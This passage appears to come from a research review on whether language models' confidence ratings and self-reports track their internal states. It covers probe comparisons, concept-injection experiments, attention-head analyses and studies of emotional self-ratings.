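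A model's ratings can come close to a probe's output without any training on it, so a close match doesn't show that training taught the model to read the same state. On the fifth of questions where the probe's output and the answer frequency differed most, a model trained on the frequencies gave ratings that were on average 41.5 percentage points from the frequency but only 12.6 points from the probe's output. The model trained on the probe's output was 10.0 points from it. The frequency-trained model also didn't copy the low labels on 134 trivia questions where the probe's output was far higher than the frequency. The frequency was 38 points below the 77% accuracy on those questions, while the model's ratings were 4 points above it. (The paper's main text says that the model inherited the labels' error, but its detailed results show otherwise.)

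A narrower test would keep the question fixed and change the answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that models are overconfident mainly because they fail to take their own answers into account when rating them, and they fine-tune models to correct this. If a trained model gave the same rating to "Uruguay" and "Belgium" as host of the first World Cup, it would be rating the question rather than the answer.

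Maths problems provide the best evidence that Qwen learned more than a list of hard trivia topics. After training on trivia alone, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.872 on maths, compared with 0.718 after the same training with the original ratings. But the trained model's ratings differed from the trivia probe's scores. The probe scored the original model's maths answers far too low, with an ECE of 0.398, while the trained model's ratings had an ECE of 0.053. The trained model was probably also using something else, perhaps signs of hesitation in its written reasoning.

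## Tests with planted states and with ratings of other states

When a model's confidence ratings disagree with a probe, researchers can't check which is closer to the model's internal confidence, because they have no independent measurement of it. They can only compare both with accuracy, which also depends on facts outside the model. Experiments on other kinds of self-report partly avoid this problem. In some, researchers plant a state in the model, so they know what it is and where it is. In others, they measure a state such as cheerfulness before and after asking the model about it, to see whether asking changes it.

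### Planting a concept

Lindsey's method, concept injection, is a form of steering. To get a vector for each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden state at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added one of the vectors to the hidden states while the model read and answered this question.

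A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, identified the concept and wrote coherently. The report had to come first because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these 2025 experiments, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injected vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the reports of injected thoughts.

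In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model answered that it detected nothing and then wrote that the ocean was calm. The planted state had affected its output without producing a correct report.

Another experiment is closer to a confidence rating because the model judges its own output. Lindsey forced Claude to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect. Claude's judgement of its output therefore depended partly on a state from before that output. In contrast, changing Gemma's state just before its answer did not affect its confidence ratings.

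Lindsey doubts that good confidence ratings are evidence of introspection. He points to earlier work in which the mechanism a model used to distinguish people and things it knew about from those it didn't appeared to be separate from the one that retrieved facts about them. A model could therefore give well-calibrated ratings by checking whether a name is familiar, without examining its own attempt to recall the answer. Such a model would be overconfident when asked for obscure facts about famous people.

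Some of the evidence on confidence fits this account. Ashuach and colleagues' probes kept more than half of their above-chance performance when they were given only a question's names and nouns. But familiarity with the names in a question can't explain why Gemma gave different ratings to different answers to the same question. The account would have to include the answer too, for instance how familiar the answer is in combination with the question.

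### How a planted state reaches the report

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses a task in which no one has to judge whether a reply counts as a success. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or change nothing, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They take the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model has no earlier text of its own to draw on.

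They then looked for the attention heads (units that carry information between token positions) that affect the answer. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that influence whether it reports any change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it names. To separate these roles, the researchers took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with the vector at one position. In the same run, they replaced the router heads' outputs with those from a run with the vector at another position. The last two columns of the table show which position the models then named. All figures are averages over six sets of labels.

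| Model | Correct position named | Correct "none" without an injection | Named the router heads' position | Named the gate heads' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 38.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 40.1% | 4.9% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a calibration run, so the accuracies don't apply to concepts in general. The accuracies also depend heavily on the labels. Without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were the letters A to J in order, but only 13% of the time when they were digits in shuffled order.

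In another test, the researchers injected a vector but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection. The models then answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads still carried the position. So a model can have information in a form that could determine its report, yet not report it because other components block it. If confidence ratings work similarly, a probe could find a good estimate of correctness in a model that still rates nearly every answer at 95%.

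How well the models located a concept also depended less on the size of the change it caused than on how strongly the gate heads responded to that change. Concepts the models located well changed the inputs to these heads by only 8% to 22% more than concepts they located poorly, but the heads' queries, which determine what the heads attend to, responded 20% to 80% more strongly to those changes. A strong internal signal of doubt might likewise have little effect on a rating if the components that produce the rating respond to it weakly. The study did not test confidence, and it leaves open whether the same heads respond to other kinds of internal change.

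### Detecting a change without identifying it

Models can sometimes tell that something has changed without being able to say what. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which don't correspond to any known concept. Opus 4.1 noticed these on 9 of 100 trials when their length matched that of a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) reviews several follow-up studies, including one by Lederman and Mahowald, and concludes that models detect interventions far more reliably than they identify them. Some of the apparent detection may come from models becoming more likely to answer "yes".

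*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows that models that process images as well as text can report detecting an injected concept without being able to identify it. The researchers found a direction related to whether a model reported an injected concept, then added that direction on trials with other concepts. With one prompt, this restored correct reports. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the model reported more detections but still could not identify the concepts.

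A confidence rating could depend on a similarly unspecific signal. The model might give a lower rating because something about an answer is unusual, without estimating the chance that the answer is right. This signal would work well on absurd answers but badly on plausible mistakes. Gemma followed that pattern, rejecting nearly all answers from unrelated subjects but approving most of its own mistakes. But a model that did estimate correctness would probably also reject absurd answers more often than plausible mistakes, because plausible mistakes are harder to recognise.

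The task with ten labelled words is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that models respond to any large disturbance. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models named the right position less often than chance.

### A signal in the confidence but not in the answer

Ferrara tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters by altering their hidden states at layer 16 while they processed standard benchmark questions. Ferrara then asked each model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. Matching "sham" runs used the same questions but left the hidden states unaltered.

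None of the eight models gave answers that reliably separated real changes from sham runs. In the largest test, with 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. The information was available inside both models, since a linear probe identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. A version of Qwen trained to report such changes was right on all 200 test runs.

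Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight, had an AUROC of 0.482, although it could often locate an injection among ten labelled words in another task. The ten-word task differed in that it told the model where a change might occur, and its designers chose the layer, strength and concepts that gave the best results. A model's failure to report a state in one test is therefore weak evidence that it can't report that state in another.

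For two models, confidence predicted whether the answer about the change was right, with an AUROC of 0.647 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.587 for GLM-4-9B. Every usable answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, so its answers were right in all the sham runs and wrong in all the altered ones. Its AUROC therefore measures how well its confidence separates the two kinds of run, and doesn't show an ability to recognize reliable answers. Its average confidence was 0.858 in the sham runs and 0.620 in the altered ones.

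Ferrara treats the Qwen result as established and the GLM result as only suggestive. These were the two highest of eight scores, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting them. GLM's confidence separated altered from sham runs only slightly better than chance (0.571, 95% interval 0.503 to 0.638).

Qwen may have reported lower confidence because the intervention directly made high numbers less likely, not because it had detected the change. The intervention considerably altered the model's next-word probabilities, and in half of the runs Ferrara applied it again while the model read the question about the change. Lower ratings in steering and swapping experiments on confidence may likewise be side effects of the disturbance. Increases, such as those Kumaran and colleagues produced by swapping Gemma's hidden states, are harder to explain this way.

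### Ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity

Planted states are artificial, so a model that reports them accurately might not do so for states that arise in ordinary use. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) studied states that vary naturally over a conversation. In the first version, from March, small models' ratings of their own emotional states appeared to track those states well. The October version, titled *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi), reaches a much more negative conclusion.

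The October experiments use eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as moving house or having another job application rejected. The researchers measured four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

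To build the wellbeing probe, for example, the researchers had each model answer 20 neutral questions twice, once when told to be sad and once when told to be happy. They computed the probe's direction from the difference between the model's average hidden states in the two conditions, adjusted so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate it. They did not use the ratings to train the probes, so the two measures are independent.

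After each turn, they asked the model to rate, for example, "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". They removed the question and answer before the conversation continued, so the model never saw its earlier ratings. Models tend to write the same few digits, so the researchers used the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They compared this rating with two readings from the probe. One was averaged over the model's last reply before the question, and the other was taken at the start of its answer.

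Among the combinations of model and state with a significant positive link, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of about 0.14), and its reading after the question explained 13.6% (about 0.37). The ratings were therefore much more closely related to the state after the question than to the state before it, which the researchers wanted to measure. The higher figure may also be inflated, because the second reading comes from the same step that produces the rating. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly pick up the number the model is about to write.

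### What the question changes

The researchers measured the effect of the question by comparing the probe's reading at the start of the rating with its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The question shifted the average reading by about 3 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last response shifted it about as much, so the emotional wording was not the cause. The model may be in a different state when it is about to write a single digit than when it is about to give advice.

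The weak link with the earlier state is a more serious problem than the large shift, which doesn't by itself make a rating useless. If the question raised every reading by 3 standard deviations, the conversations would keep the same order, and a rating could still show where the state had been higher.

The ratings were not specific to the state in question either. A rating was more closely related to its own state's probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. About 8 would be expected by chance if the four probes were equally good predictors. The ratings of different states also tended to rise and fall together (average correlation 0.23), although the probe readings did not (−0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it).

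The models' ratings of themselves were also related to their ratings of the user, by 0.27 to 0.38 on a standardised scale. For focus, self-ratings were more strongly related to ratings of the user (0.38) than to third-person ratings of the assistant (0.31). So the models may have been partly reporting a general impression of the conversation. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user more clearly, but their ratings weren't more specific to the matching probe.

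Steering along the probes' directions changed the ratings as expected. This causal link meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection if the report is also accurate, but it shows little about how closely a rating follows natural changes in the state. If a state explains 2% of the variance in ratings, a natural rise of 1 standard deviation in the state is associated with a rise of only 0.14 standard deviations in the rating. If the effect is causal and linear, steering the state up by 5 standard deviations would raise the rating by 0.7 standard deviations, which an experimenter could easily detect. Steering experiments on confidence have the same limitation.

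### Why the conclusion changed

In the March version, Martorell compared ratings with probe readings taken before the question in 40 conversations per model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A fitted curve explained 12% to 54% of the variance, and in the best case for Llama-3.1-8B it explained about 93%. Martorell concluded that numerical self-reports were a workable way to track emotional states. In the October version, Martorell advises against using a self-report to measure a state unless researchers have shown that it tracks the state that was present before the question.

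The new readings after the question can't explain the lower figures, because both versions also measured the state before the question. One likely reason is that the October analysis adjusts for turn number. Suppose wellbeing and its rating both fall steadily over a conversation but otherwise vary independently. If the shared trend accounts for half the variance of each, their correlation will be 0.5 across all turns and 0 within any single turn.

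This adjustment probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Without it, the October correlations after the question averaged only 0.44 for wellbeing, 0.39 for interest, 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity. The later version also used more models, more conversations and differently constructed probes. Its 2.0% is an average over models, while the highest March figures came from particular models and states.

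### How far this applies to confidence

Martorell and Bianchi contrast their results with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that Gemma evaluates an answer before anyone asks for a rating. But in both studies, the question can't change earlier hidden states, so those from the model's last reply are still available when it rates its wellbeing. Kumaran and colleagues have stronger evidence that the model uses such states, because changing Gemma's state just after an answer changed its confidence rating. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that ratings of emotional states draw on the state before the question.

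The sizes of the effects are harder to compare. Gemma's state after an answer explained about 75% of the variance in its confidence ratings, far more than 2.0% or 13.6%. But Kumaran and colleagues fitted that regression to the ratings themselves, so it could use anything in the hidden state that predicted them. Variables that researchers defined independently of the ratings explained much less. Log-probabilities explained about 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and Miao and Ungar's accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. By this fairer comparison, confidence ratings don't clearly track internal states better than the emotional ratings do.

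The effect of asking also depends on when the request comes. If it follows the answer, it can't affect the answer or any state stored beside it. But users often ask for an answer and a confidence rating in the same message, and the request could then affect both the answer and the state.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* by removing the request from prompts for 30 models on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. In models tuned to follow instructions, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.875 with the request and 0.881 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy did not change significantly either. Martorell and Bianchi cite this result as a contrast with their own.

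In base models, removing the request raised the average probability from 0.569 or 0.596, depending on the prompt, to 0.617. The prompts with the request also included two example answers with confidence scores of 4 to 6 out of 10. The researchers removed these scores along with the request but kept the example answers. The scores might have made the models less certain, so the increase may not come only from removing the request.

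The study is only indirect evidence about hidden states. Zhang and colleagues compared average answer probabilities, which could stay the same even if the request for confidence raised some and lowered others. The hidden states could also change in ways that don't affect the answer. A test closer to *Don't Ask* would compare the hidden states just after the same answer, with and without that earlier request.

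Other text before the question did affect the ratings. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence of criticism, praise or irrelevant chatter to the prompts of three models. All three kinds of sentence raised the average rating, from 8.43 out of 10 to between 8.61 and 8.81. They also lowered the correlation between ratings and log-probability confidence from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their answer probabilities changed neither figure significantly.

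The specificity tests in *Don't Ask* would also be useful for studying confidence ratings. Researchers could ask a model to rate how likely its answer is to be right, how obscure the topic is and how likely a typical student would be to answer correctly. They could then swap the state after the answer and see which ratings change. If all three changed equally, the state would probably represent something more general than the model's confidence in that answer.
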